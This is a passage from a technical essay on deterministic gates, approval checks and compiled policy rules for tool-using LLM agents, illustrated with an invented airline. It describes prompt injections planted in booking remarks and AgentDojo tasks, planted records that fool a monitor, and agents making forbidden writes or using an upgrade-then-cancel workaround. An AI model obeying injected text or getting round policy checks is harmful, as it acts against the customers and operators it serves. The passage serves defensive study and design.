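A value from a trustworthy source can still be the wrong one. In an example from *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the user authorised an email to a manager, but the model picked the legal team's address from the company directory. There was no attacker, and the directory was a reliable source. The same error could occur in the airline example if a customer had two bookings, both less than a day old, and the model took the wrong booking number from the customer's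 own profile. That number would pass checks on format, ownership, age and provenance.

The proposed remedy is to record what the user authorised and compare each argument with that record. This works well when the user names the value. This customer said only "the booking I made yesterday", so the record would be just as vague, and the confirmation step would have to catch the mistake.

### Confirmation and repeated calls

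Barres and colleagues require their airline agent to list the details of a change and obtain an explicit "yes" before making it. As with Soteria, rules that cover only tool calls can't check for a "yes" in the chat. Kamath and colleagues therefore gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, which only records the approval in the log used to check the rules. But the model calls this tool itself, so if it mistakes "okay, and what would I get back?" for a "yes", it can record an approval that the customer never gave.

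*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) looks for the confirmation in the user's messages instead. Its rule accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the relevant history and doesn't tie it to a particular reservation, so a "yes" to a seat change on one booking could allow the agent to cancel another. A safer gate would store the exact call, have ordinary software describe it to the customer, and accept a "yes" for that call only.

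Repeated calls are mostly a problem after a timeout. As *RetryBench* (2026) explains, the first call may have failed, may still be running, or may have finished without showing up in a later lookup. Retrying is right if the first call failed, but in the other two cases it creates a duplicate.

The standard solution is an idempotency key, a label that accompanies every attempt at the same operation so that the server carries it out at most once. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds the key as

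$$k = \text{hash}(\text{agent}, \text{action type}, \text{payload}, \text{time bucket})$$

The software should compute this key once and reuse it, since a key recomputed after the time bucket changes would look like a new request.

Many tools don't accept keys. In the test environment of *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), only two of the eleven write operations that needed a key accepted one. Without a key, the gate can look up whether the first attempt has taken effect, but the lookup may miss a request still in progress. Agents in that study did worse with such a lookup than without one, because they relied on it when they should have escalated. If `issue_refund` takes no key, the airline should probably block the repeat and hand the case to a person. It should also turn off any automatic retries beneath the gate, because they would resend the refund without the gate or the model detecting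 it.

### How much do state checks help?

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested simple gates on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. They used the corrected tasks, which matters because Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original set reports known faults in 24 of the 50. Each gate is a function

$$g(\text{tool name}, \text{arguments}, \text{database state}) \rightarrow \{\text{allow}, \text{reject}\}$$

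It is a small piece of Python that reads the database, writes nothing and calls no model. If a gate rejects the call, the tool never runs, and the agent gets a structured reason in place of the result. The gates fail open. The four of them checked:

- whether the fare, the time since booking, the insurance and any flown segments allow a cancellation
- whether a baggage change fits the customer's allowance
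- whether an update would change the number of passengers, which the policy forbids
- whether the agent had read a record before writing to it

Without gates, gpt-4o-mini succeeded in 29.6% of 250 runs. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong even though no tool had raised an error. These silent failures are hard to fix by retrying, because the operator can't see from the log that a retry is needed.

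With the gates, success rose to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). In a replication with 15 new random seeds per task, success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, almost the same gain. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of tasks in all five runs, up from 8%.

If the gates caused the improvement, it should show up where they fire:

$$\Delta_{\text{aggregate}} \approx p_{\text{fire}} \times \Delta_{\text{fire}}$$

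At least one gate fired on 26 of the 50 tasks, and success on those tasks rose by 19.2 points. They account for about 10 points of the overall 12.4-point gain (0.52 × 19.2). Success on the other tasks rose by 5 points, which could be chance. The clearest example is a task where the customer lies to get a forbidden cancellation. The gated agent handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while ungated agents each did so in at most one of 16, because the gate checks the facts in the database instead of relying on the customer's claims.

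Reddy and colleagues then audited every rejection, including those from a fifth gate they had left out of the main set. They counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's reference solution does not include the rejected write.

| Gate | Correct rejections | Change in success when removed from the set of five |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 of 161 | −2 |
| Read before write | 70 of 90 | +3 |
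| Baggage allowance | 2 of 42 | +3 |
| Basic economy | 15 of 18 | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 of 9 | +4 |

The baggage gate was right only 5% of the time. A mistake in a deterministic rule recurs whenever the same case comes up, so gates need testing like any other code.

Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate accounts for almost all of the gain. The last column supports this only weakly, because a loss of 2 is small compared with a gain of 12.4, and removing any of the other gates seemed to help, even the passenger gate, which was never wrong. Some of this is probably noise, but a correct rejection doesn't complete the task. On one task, the gate repeatedly rejected the agent's calls, and the agent failed all five times.

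There is less evidence that gates help stronger models. With gpt-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and there was no replication. Results got worse on three tasks where gates fired. The evidence is stronger that the model still proposed forbidden writes, since gates fired in 43 of its 250 runs.

Gates did not raise success in two negative controls, which help show when gates are useful. The retail tools in τ²-bench enforce many of their own rules, and adding gates there lowered success slightly, from 40 to 37 of 64 runs, largely because a bug blocked corrected retries. On 200 entries from BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, a gate that checked calls against the schema never fired, and success was 52.5% without it and 51.0% with it.

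Reddy and colleagues tested the gates on the same tasks they used to write them, and saw a positive result only in the airline domain. They didn't test whether repeating the rules forcefully in the prompt would have helped as much. That couldn't have helped in the case where the customer lied, but it might have helped with the other failures.

### Where to spend the effort

An agent makes many calls, and checking them all equally would waste time and annoy customers. To find out which steps matter, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, compared τ-bench runs with successful reference runs. They counted the extra or missing actions in each run, separately for state-changing and read-only actions, and fitted a logistic regression of success on the two counts.

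| Model | Airline: cut in the odds of success per extra or missing state-changing action | Same for a read-only action | Retail: state-changing | Retail: read-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 4% | 65% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 91% | 11% | 55% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 19% | 92% | 9% |

These figures are odds, not probabilities. For GPT-5 on airline tasks, one state-changing deviation would lower a 50% chance of success to about 12%, while one read-only deviation would lower it to 49%.

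This result is partly due to τ-bench scoring the final database, so an extra cancellation nearly always fails the task, while an extra lookup never does directly. The regression also counts actions but ignores their arguments, so cancelling the wrong booking instead of the right one doesn't count as a deviation. The practical conclusion still seems right, because the benchmark's scoring matches what the airline would mind most. State-changing actions made up only 14% to 18% of steps, so checking them thoroughly is feasible.

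SABER, the system that Cuadron and colleagues built on this finding, has an auxiliary model describe each state-changing call to the user in plain language and ask for confirmation. SABER also reminds the acting model of the relevant rules and trims old material from the conversation. On a corrected version of the airline tasks, Qwen3-Thinking improved from 58.0% to 68.0% with the reminder, 68.7% with the confirmation and 78.7% with both. All three variants included the trimming. On the corrected retail tasks, Qwen3-Thinking scored over 80% with either measure alone but 77.7% with both, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with the full system than without it.

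In SABER, after the user replies, the agent's next action runs directly, so nothing guarantees that it is the action the user approved.

For the airline, this suggests running the checks that take little compute on every call and asking the customer to confirm only `cancel_booking` and `issue_refund`. A judge model, if worthwhile at all, is also most worthwhile on these two calls. Ownership needs checking on every lookup, because a lookup can expose another customer's data without changing the database.

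### Rule languages and privilege limits

Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates as separate functions. With dozens of rules, it helps to have a common language for them. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give each rule a trigger, a condition and a response. In their notation, the 24-hour rule would be:

```
rule @late_cancellation
trigger cancel_booking
check older_than_24_hours
enforce llm_self_examine
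end
```

The airline writes `older_than_24_hours` as an ordinary function. If a call violates the rule, the pipeline can stop the run, ask the user to inspect the action, carry out a predefined action, or return the violation to the model so that it can choose another step. Stopping the run here would prevent the agent from saving the seat preference.

With hand-written rules, AgentSpec intercepted over 90% of unsafe code executions. In a simulated household, it stopped every hazardous action in ten categories, while the completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. It added only milliseconds of delay. Wang, Poskitt and Sun wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so the results are better evidence of what its rule language can express than of how well it protects against unforeseen risks.

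Agent-C, the system of Kamath and colleagues, is better suited to rules about order. It keeps a log of every call with its inputs, its output and the relevant database state. The airline could write:

```
before(cancel_booking(booking_id=b1), True,
       get_booking(booking_id=b2),
       b1 == b2 && state(hours_since_purchase(b1)) <= 24)
```

This requires an earlier lookup of the same booking and an age of at most 24 hours. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C appends it to the log $\tau$ and uses a solver to check whether the log and the rules $\Psi$ can both be true (whether $[\![\tau]\!] \land [\![\Psi]\!]$ has a solution). If there is no solution, the call can't run. With open-weight models, Agent-C returns to the start of the call and has the model generate another. With commercial models, which don't expose the probabilities needed for this, it prompts the model again. After a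 set number of failures, it gives the model an error message instead.

Conformance was 100% in every test, as the design guarantees for rules that someone has encoded. Safe success is the more informative measure:

| Model and domain | No guard | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 25.5% | 37.4% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 17.3% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 76.5% | not tested | 80.5% |
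| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0% | not tested | 43.5% |

Agent-C helps small models much more than strong ones. Agents using it don't always complete more tasks than those using AgentSpec, although AgentSpec let violations through in about a fifth of the Qwen3-32B airline runs. Agent-C's advantage for strong models is clearer when the customer is malicious. On 17 adversarial retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful goal in 29% of cases without a guard and in none with Agent-C. Agent-C also increased the time Qwen3-32B took on an ordinary task from 333 seconds without a guard to 480.

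Kamath and colleagues found that gates helped in retail, where Reddy and colleagues had found them useless. This is probably because Reddy and colleagues' gates repeated what the tools already checked, such as whether an order was still pending. Kamath and colleagues added rules about what must come first, such as verifying the customer's identity. A tool can therefore be self-enforcing for one rule and policy-permissive for another, so the airline has to check whether the tool enforces each rule.

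*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies least privilege, meaning the agent may make only the calls that the current task needs. Each policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calling a tool with certain arguments. Forbidding rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

A language model drafts the policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. A solver then compares the old policy $P$ with the new one $P'$. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that $P$ allows, an update is a narrowing when

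$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Progent automatically applies updates that narrow an agent's permissions. It treats any other update as an expansion, which a person or a preset rule must approve. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval.

In the airline example, the first policy might allow `cancel_booking` on any of the customer's bookings. Once the agent has found yesterday's booking, an update restricts the tool to that booking number. If the agent then follows the line planted in the remarks field and tries to cancel the other booking, no rule allows the call. Even if the injection leads the model that drafts the policy to propose allowing it, the solver will classify the change as an expansion. This protection depends on the approver, and it is lost if the customer approves every request or the system is set to do so.

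Progent's conditions cover only the tool's name and arguments, so they wouldn't stop the 26-hour cancellation, whose arguments match the customer's request. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the privileges the task needs, such as tricking an agent into choosing the attacker's product from several valid options. An airline would want both a privilege limit and a state check. Systems like *NOMOS* (2026) try to automate turning a long written policy into such rules.

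### When the data changes before the write

A gate that reads the database, approves the call and then lets the tool write leaves a gap between the reading and the writing. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, studied what can go wrong in that gap, using sixteen infrastructure operations on a PostgreSQL database. They compared three guards that run at the moment of writing:

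- A global epoch guard blocks the write if anything in the system has changed since the agent read it.
- A version guard blocks it if that particular record has changed.
- A predicate guard tests the conditions for the action again and ignores all other changes.

For the airline, a predicate guard could be one database statement that tests and writes together:

```sql
UPDATE bookings SET status = 'cancelled'
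WHERE id = 'K7Q2MD' AND status = 'active'
  AND purchased_at >= now() - interval '24 hours';
```

If a colleague adds a meal request to the booking, this statement still allows a legitimate cancellation, whereas a version guard would block it because the record has changed. If the 24 hours run out while the customer is thinking, this statement cancels nothing, but a version guard would allow the cancellation because the record hasn't changed.

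All three guards prevented every unsafe write in the scripted tests of declared conditions, but they differed in how often they blocked actions needlessly. Across 1,600 harmless changes, the epoch guard blocked 100% of the actions, the version guard 80% and the predicate guard none. The 80% depends on the mix of changes that Zheng and colleagues chose, so it isn't an estimate for real systems. When they varied the mix under heavy traffic, the version guard needlessly blocked 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts.

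When another change landed between a separate check and the write, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. When changes came at random times, at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe with a separate check. An airline could reasonably accept that risk for seat changes, but less easily for refunds.

Version guards have another weakness if the agent supplies the version number. Some small models supplied a different number from the one they had seen, and sometimes it matched the record's new version by chance. As a result, unsafe writes got through in 4.9% of decisions. No unsafe writes got through when the software stored the number itself.

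The predicate guard catches only the hazards covered by its list of conditions. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that the list didn't cover, such as an exhausted quota recorded in another table, and the guard let all five through. The version guard stopped three of them because it blocks on changes that nobody thought to list. It also blocks more calls needlessly, but that may be worth accepting for a rare and irreversible action.

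### What a rejection message should contain

The rejection message affects what the agent does next. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 1,839 blocked actions for which no retry was safe, using four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters.

| Information given to the agent | Share that tried the unsafe action again |
|---|---|
| The version has changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the data | 48.2% |
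| The version has changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
| A precondition failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, and the value found | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement came from supplying current data and saying that a precondition had failed. Naming the condition helped a little more, but by less than the five points Zheng and colleagues had set in advance as a meaningful difference. The guard would have blocked the retries anyway, but fewer retries mean less delay and fewer loops. Some of the gain that Reddy and colleagues report may therefore come from the explanation and not from the block, as they acknowledge.

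Progent's default message gives the reason, suggests trying other tools or arguments, and restates the user's task. Restating the task is useful because the agent still has a seat preference to save. The suggestion is riskier when the policy simply forbids the action. It could encourage the upgrade-then-cancel workaround that He and colleagues saw. For the 26-hour booking, a better message would be:

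```json
{
  "status": "rejected",
  "rule": "basic economy: cancel within 24 hours of purchase",
  "found": "26 hours since purchase",
  "retry": "no other arguments or tools make this cancellation permissible",
  "next": "explain the limit to the customer and continue with the seat preference"
}
```

For malformed calls, the message should instead name the bad field and the expected format, since a corrected retry is what the airline wants.

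AWS advises returning the category of failure but not stack traces, infrastructure details or other internals that would help someone probe the system. The message shouldn't reveal other customers' data either. If a booking belongs to someone else, the agent should get the same "not found" message as for a number that doesn't exist. Otherwise, a stranger could use the messages to discover which booking numbers are real. The message also shouldn't copy text from the remarks field, because instructions planted there could then also reach the model through the gate's message. The full details can go in a log that only the airline's staff can read.

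## How are an organisation's own rules turned into checks?

Every gate needs a rule, but a company can buy only some of its rules. Malformed dates, leaked passwords, insults and typical injection phrases look much the same everywhere, so one vendor can write generic validators for all its clients. The airline has to write its own domain rules, such as the 24-hour limit or the rule that refunds above $500 need a supervisor.

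Domain rules usually need facts that a text filter can't read, which affects where each check should sit.

| Check | Kind | Where to put it |
|---|---|---|
| Types and required fields | Generic | The tool's schema |
| Secrets and card numbers | Generic | A filter on answers, memory writes and outgoing arguments |
| Toxic language | Generic | A filter on answers |
| Injection patterns | Generic | A filter on observations |
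| Refund window | Domain | The tool itself, or a gate that reads the booking and the clock |
| Approval limit | Domain | A gate that reads earlier refunds and can pause for a person |

Models enforce an organisation's prohibitions poorly without such checks. *COMPASS* tested seven models on 5,920 queries across eight industry scenarios, each with lists of what the organisation allows and forbids. The models handled over 95% of legitimate requests correctly but refused only 13% to 40% of adversarial requests for forbidden things.

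### How far generic rules go

Some rules are written to suit any company, such as "no irreversible action without approval". *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how well five such rules work. Each rule requires approval before one type of risky action: deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a setting or device. A monitor checked recordings of earlier runs, not live agents. The recordings came from GPT-4o on AgentDojo and from STAC, a set of 483 attacks assembled from tool calls that mostly look harmless one at a time.

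The rules fired on 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8% of the STAC attacks. They also fired on 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%). In banking, where ordinary tasks involve moving money, they fired on 79.2% of harmless runs. A gate with these rules would have interrupted those harmless runs, although a replay can't show how many would then have failed.

The main reason is that AgentDojo's user sends one message and then leaves the agent alone, so there is never an approval to find and the rules fire on every action of a risky type. In τ-bench's customer-service conversations, by contrast, the customer gave explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs. A generic approval rule should therefore raise fewer false alarms for the airline, but it would still allow the 26-hour cancellation once the customer agreed.

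Adding a fact about the domain reduced false alarms. For banking, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the approval rule for transfers with one that fires only if the payee has never appeared in the account's records. The number of harmless runs flagged fell from 11 of 25 to 6 of 25, but the share of successful attacks caught also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. Twenty-five runs is a small sample, but the narrower rule also removed 75 flags across 700 harmless banking runs from many models.

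That fact must also come from a source the attacker can't write to. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line formatted like an account record, 94% of the flagged banking runs passed. They then accepted a payee only if it came from a lookup the agent had actually made. This stopped all the planted lines without reducing detection, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who controls the queried tool.

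### One clause, from prose to predicate

The invented airline's cancellation rule has no exceptions, so the fuller rule in τ²-bench is a better example. Under that rule, an agent can't cancel a trip if the customer has already flown part of it. Otherwise, it may cancel if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason for cancelling.

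To turn this into a check, someone has to name the tool it governs, here `cancel_booking`, and write the conditions as a predicate, a formula that is true or false for a given booking:

$$\text{may\_cancel} = \neg F \land \big(A \le 24 \;\lor\; C \;\lor\; B \;\lor\; (I \land R)\big)$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Source of the fact |
|---|---|---|
| $F$ | The customer has flown part of the trip | Flight records and the clock |
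| $A$ | Hours since purchase | Booking record and the clock |
| $C$ | The airline cancelled the flight | Flight records |
| $B$ | The ticket is business class | Booking record |
| $I$ | The customer has travel insurance | Booking record |
| $R$ | The insurance covers the reason | What the customer says |

If the basic economy booking made 26 hours ago has no insurance and its flights are running normally, every condition inside the large brackets is false, and the gate blocks the call.

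Writing the formula exposes questions that the prose leaves open. The prose doesn't say whether $B$ refers to the cabin at purchase or the cabin now, which determines whether the upgrade-then-cancel workaround is allowed. It also doesn't say whether $C$ is true when the airline cancels only one of a trip's two flights. Whoever is responsible for the fare rules should answer these questions, even though a programmer could.

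A gate also needs a verdict for when a fact is missing. *NOMOS*, which describes a compiler that turns written policies into gates, distinguishes preconditions from prohibitions. A precondition blocks a call until its condition is true, so a missing fact blocks the call, whereas a prohibition blocks a call only while its condition is true, so a missing fact lets the call through. For the airline, the precondition "block unless `may_cancel` is true" is safer. If the purchase time has no time zone, the gate should treat $A$ as unknown and block the call unless another exception applies.

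Temporal logic can express the 24-hour window directly. Kekatos and colleagues write the violation "data left without a consent from the past 24 hours" as the first line below, and the same pattern gives a cancellation rule:

$$\text{export}(o) \land \neg\,\text{ONCE}[0,24]\;\text{consent}(o)$$
$$\text{cancel}(b) \land \neg\,\text{ONCE}[0,24]\;\text{purchase}(b)$$

This works well for events in the agent's own log, such as a confirmation. But the customer probably bought the ticket on the website, so the purchase isn't in that log, and it's simpler to subtract one time from the other.

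### When the database can't settle a condition

$R$ can't be checked against a database field, because the reason for cancelling exists only in what the customer says. The simplest response is to leave $R$ out, as the hand-written rules that *NOMOS* uses for scoring do. Those rules therefore count an insured cancellation as compliant even if the insurance doesn't cover the reason.

Another option is to let a language model supply only the missing fact. In *VeriGuard* (2025), a model reads the agent's data and fills in the arguments of a fixed policy function, which computes the verdict. The airline could do this for $R$ alone and read the other five facts from its records. A persuasive customer could then affect $R$ but not the 24-hour limit. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a model instead checks the whole action against the dialogue.

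*PolicyGuide* (2026) is stricter. It instructs the checking model to require facts that a tool has confirmed, plus the user's consent where the policy asks for it. The software blocks any state-changing tool until these requirements are met. A reason that only the customer has stated wouldn't qualify. For the airline, I would store a reason that the customer chooses from a fixed list, and send expensive or doubtful claims to a person. The gate can then check the stored value, but not whether the customer is honest.

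### Limits that apply to a total

An approval limit is easy to compute for one call, but checking one call at a time may not be enough. If refunds above $500 need a supervisor, three refunds of $400 each pass a check on the individual amount. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) includes a category for such cases, the cumulative sum violation, in which every step passes its own check while the workflow breaks the policy. The airline's rule should therefore add the new refund $x$ to earlier refunds for the same customer over some period:

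$$x + \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{refunds}} \text{amount}(c) \le 500$$

Two sessions could still read the same total and issue refunds at the same moment. Zheng and colleagues tested a similar problem, in which one process deletes a record while another adds a reference to it. A check inside the delete statement missed the new reference in all 100 overlapping trials. Making both processes take a lock first eliminated the error and added a median of about 0.2 milliseconds.

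When a refund exceeds the limit, the gate should wait for a person to approve it. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that scans an agent's generated code for calls to sensitive tools and waits for approval before running it. If several approval rules match, only the one with the highest priority applies. The airline would therefore have to rank its rules carefully, because a low limit for new customers has no effect if a more general rule outranks it.

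### Compiling a whole policy

Writing one predicate by hand is manageable, but a real policy may have dozens of clauses. NOMOS automates most of this work in four passes, only one of which uses a language model.

- *Parse* splits the policy document into clauses and records the section each came from.
- *Extract* asks a language model to turn each clause into candidate rules. The model doesn't write code. It completes the sentence "block when ..." with a condition from a fixed list and names the tools to guard. The compiler runs this pass five times and keeps the rules that a majority of runs agree on.
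- *Resolve* tests whether each candidate can work with the tools that exist, then repairs or rejects it. The vote takes place after these tests.
- *Materialise* writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

People still write the list of conditions, 34 across the three τ²-bench domains, and the code that evaluates each one. They also record in two tables which tools can satisfy each condition and which arguments it reads. These tables let *Resolve* detect faulty rules by comparing names, without a theorem prover.

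At runtime, the gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent's claim that the customer has approved a change does not affect the verdict. Each confirmation covers only one write, so the agent has to ask again before retrying a failed write.

### The login rule that blocked logging in

The retail policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. No conversation could have got past this rule, because it also blocked the two lookup tools used for authentication, one by email and the other by name and postcode.

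The repair is simple. If $T$ is the set of tools that a rule guards and $E$ is the set of tools that can satisfy its condition, the compiler replaces $T$ with

$$T \setminus E$$

so the rule still protects the customer's orders but leaves the two lookup tools open.

*NOMOS* counts this and other defects in the two policies it evaluates:

| Outcome for candidate rules | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
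|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool that would satisfy it: repaired | 0 | 4 |
| Demands confirmation for read-only tools: repaired | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an argument that the tool doesn't have: tool removed from the rule | 8 | 1 |
| Has a condition that no available tool can satisfy: rejected | 5 | 0 |
| Guards "all tools" and can't be narrowed: rejected | 11 | 2 |
| Won too few votes: rejected | 3 | 1 |
| Duplicates another candidate: merged | 42 | 45 |
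| Rules enforced | 10 | 5 |

The columns add up to more than the number of candidates because a repaired rule stays in the pool. Most of the reduction from 79 to 10 and from 53 to 5 comes from merging duplicates, as one would expect after five runs over the same text. The structural defects affected 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail ones.

When all the checks were removed in a test on a separate set of extracted candidates, 8 of the compiler's 14 airline rules and 3 of its 5 retail rules could never work properly. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes. One of its rules required authentication in the airline domain, which has no authentication tool, so it would have blocked all 14 tools.

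*Resolve* checks rules for deadlocks one at a time, so it misses some deadlocks that involve two rules. If each rule guards the tool that would satisfy the other, both rules pass the check but the agent still gets stuck.

### Replaying rules over old conversations

A rule can also be workable but wrong. The telecom policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time the agent should send one. The rule passed every structural check because the tools and arguments in it were real.

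The developers caught this by replaying the rules over recorded conversations from an agent without a gate. For each pair of rule and tool, they counted how many calls the rule would have refused in runs that the benchmark scored as successful. The payment rule would have refused 47 of 49 calls to the payment tool, or 95.9%, which is above the 90% threshold for raising an alarm. The same condition would have refused none of the 44 calls to the tool that restores a suspended phone line. The right repair was therefore to detach the payment tool from the rule and leave the rest of the rule unchanged.

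Replay requires no new tests and no language model, but it detects only rules that refuse nearly everything. On the airline policy, the confirmation rule would have refused 5 of 6 successful booking calls without triggering the alarm. This may be acceptable because a live agent, unlike a recording, can ask for confirmation and try again. A successful run may also contain violations that the benchmark didn't detect, so some of the refusals were probably correct.

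### Did the compiled rules reduce violations?

The developers tested the gates on τ²-bench with a small open-weight model, gemma-4-26B, as the agent. They scored the runs with separate hand-written rules, because scoring a gate with its own rules would be circular.

| Domain | Violations without the gate | Violations with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 state-changing calls (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
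| Retail | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

On airline tasks, the gated agent made a third as many changes because the gate blocked 226 attempts, so its violation rate may be lower partly because it did less. But task success on a single attempt was 47.6% with the gate and 39.2% without it, which suggests that most of the lost calls weren't useful, although the confidence interval for that gain just includes zero. The retail tasks give clearer evidence about violations, because the number of calls barely changed. Task success there was 50.2% with the gate and 52.4% without it, a difference that could be chance.

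The size of the improvement also depends on how one reads the confirmation clause. The scoring rules require a separate "yes" for every change. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the gate still produces a large reduction. The airline violation rate falls from 36.8% to 2.6%, and the retail rate falls from 13.6% to 5.3%.

Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involved two clauses that the compiler never turned into rules. One limits where a refund can go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for itself. The compiler produced candidate rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy.

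### A fixed policy or a policy for each task?

NOMOS compiles the organisation's policy once. Progent, the privilege system described earlier, can instead have a model write a policy for each user request. *NOMOS* compares the two on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with the same agent model and the same attacks:

| Condition | Attack success | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
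| Progent, automatic policies | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Progent's 16 failures were all in tasks where the request didn't name the recipient's account. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a bill "like last month". A policy written from that request has no account number to check against, so the attacker's number passes. The NOMOS rule covers every task and allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who appear in the account's transaction history.

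This comparison somewhat favours NOMOS. AgentDojo has no written policies, so NOMOS's developers wrote the banking policy themselves and revised it once after an earlier version made harmless tasks fail. They could test only the automatic form of Progent. The difference in benign utility between the two systems could also be due to chance, because there were only 16 tasks.

The count of zero successful attacks leaves out 8 of 288 attacked runs in which the injection led the agent to pay someone already in the transaction history. The gate allowed these payments because the recipient was known, and AgentDojo doesn't count them as successful attacks because the attacker didn't receive the money. In one run, Llama-3.3-70B made four such payments of $10,000 each, although the user had only asked a question. A limit on the total amount paid would have helped in that run.

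### The cost to harmless tasks

Similar rules for AgentDojo's other environments had very different effects on ordinary work:

| Environment | Benign utility without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Workspace (office work) | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The difference depends mainly on whether users name the things they want the agent to act on. A bank customer usually names the payee or has paid them before. But a Slack user might ask the agent to summarise an article that Bob posted and send it to the team. The agent finds the link by reading Bob's message, just as it would find an attacker's link, so the rule blocks both.

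This is a reason for the airline to accept booking numbers from the customer's profile, as suggested earlier, as well as those the customer types.

### Other ways to produce the rules

In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the guard code. The first step links each policy sentence to the tools it governs. For example, it splits τ-bench's cancellation clause into separate rules about timing, insurance and confirmation, all attached to the cancellation tool. The model also writes examples of permitted and forbidden requests, which become tests. It then writes the guard and revises it until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts.

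The finished guards did less well on 61 hand-written tests. They passed 82% when a person had prepared the links between sentences and tools, and 75% when a model had. They failed more often by blocking permitted requests than by allowing forbidden ones. Still, on 22 airline tasks where the customer asks for something forbidden, the guards raised the agent's success rate from 45.0% to 68.5%. The share of tasks on which the agent succeeded in all ten attempts rose from 22.7% to 50.0%. Repeating the policy to the agent before each action instead raised that share only to 27.3%. Guards should help most on tasks like these, and the results don't show how they would affect ordinary requests.

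FORGE translates the policy into Datalog, a logic language for deriving conclusions from facts and if-then rules. According to *NOMOS*, FORGE tracks how each of the agent's actions depends on earlier ones, so rules can refer to where information came from. A language model writes the translation, and people review it using checks that compare it with the source clauses. Other analyses look for contradictory or redundant rules. On six selected τ²-bench tasks, successful runs rose from 52 of 90 to 88 of 90, but six tasks are too few to show how FORGE would perform on a whole benchmark.

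VeriGuard aims for a stronger guarantee. A model writes each policy function, and a program verifier tries to prove that it satisfies a contract of the form

$$\{P\}\; \text{code} \;\{Q\}$$

which means that if $P$ is true before the code runs, $Q$ is true afterwards. If the proof fails, the verifier supplies a counterexample and the model tries again. The weak point is the step that fills in the function's arguments, because it uses a language model. As with Soteria, a correct proof is no protection against a wrong booking age.

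Mondl and colleagues, whose work *NOMOS* summarises, translate an agent's instructions into Cedar, a language for access-control policies. A model proposes the policies, and Cedar's analyser rejects those that have no effect or conflict with others. Mondl and colleagues also replay recorded runs of a medical agent to measure how much of the original specification the policies cover.

| Approach | Guarantee | Human labour |
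|---|---|---|
| Hand-written gates | The same facts always give the same verdict | Write, test and update every rule |
| Generated code, Zwerdling and colleagues | The code has passed the generated tests, if the loop succeeded | Review the links between sentences and tools |
| FORGE | Fixed verdicts, with analyses for contradictions and redundancy | Review the Datalog translation |
| VeriGuard | The code meets its contract for every input the contract covers | Supply and check a formal contract for each policy |
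| Cedar policies | The analyser has found no empty or conflicting policies | Review the coverage and maintain the Cedar software |
| NOMOS | No rule has one of the listed structural defects | Write the list of conditions and their code for each domain |

Soteria's specifications are most like VeriGuard's, and its proof covers the agent's plan. For an airline with five rules, I would write the gates by hand, because reviewing any of these translations would probably take as long. Automatic compilation makes more sense when a policy is many pages long, or when many departments each have their own.

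### When the translation is wrong

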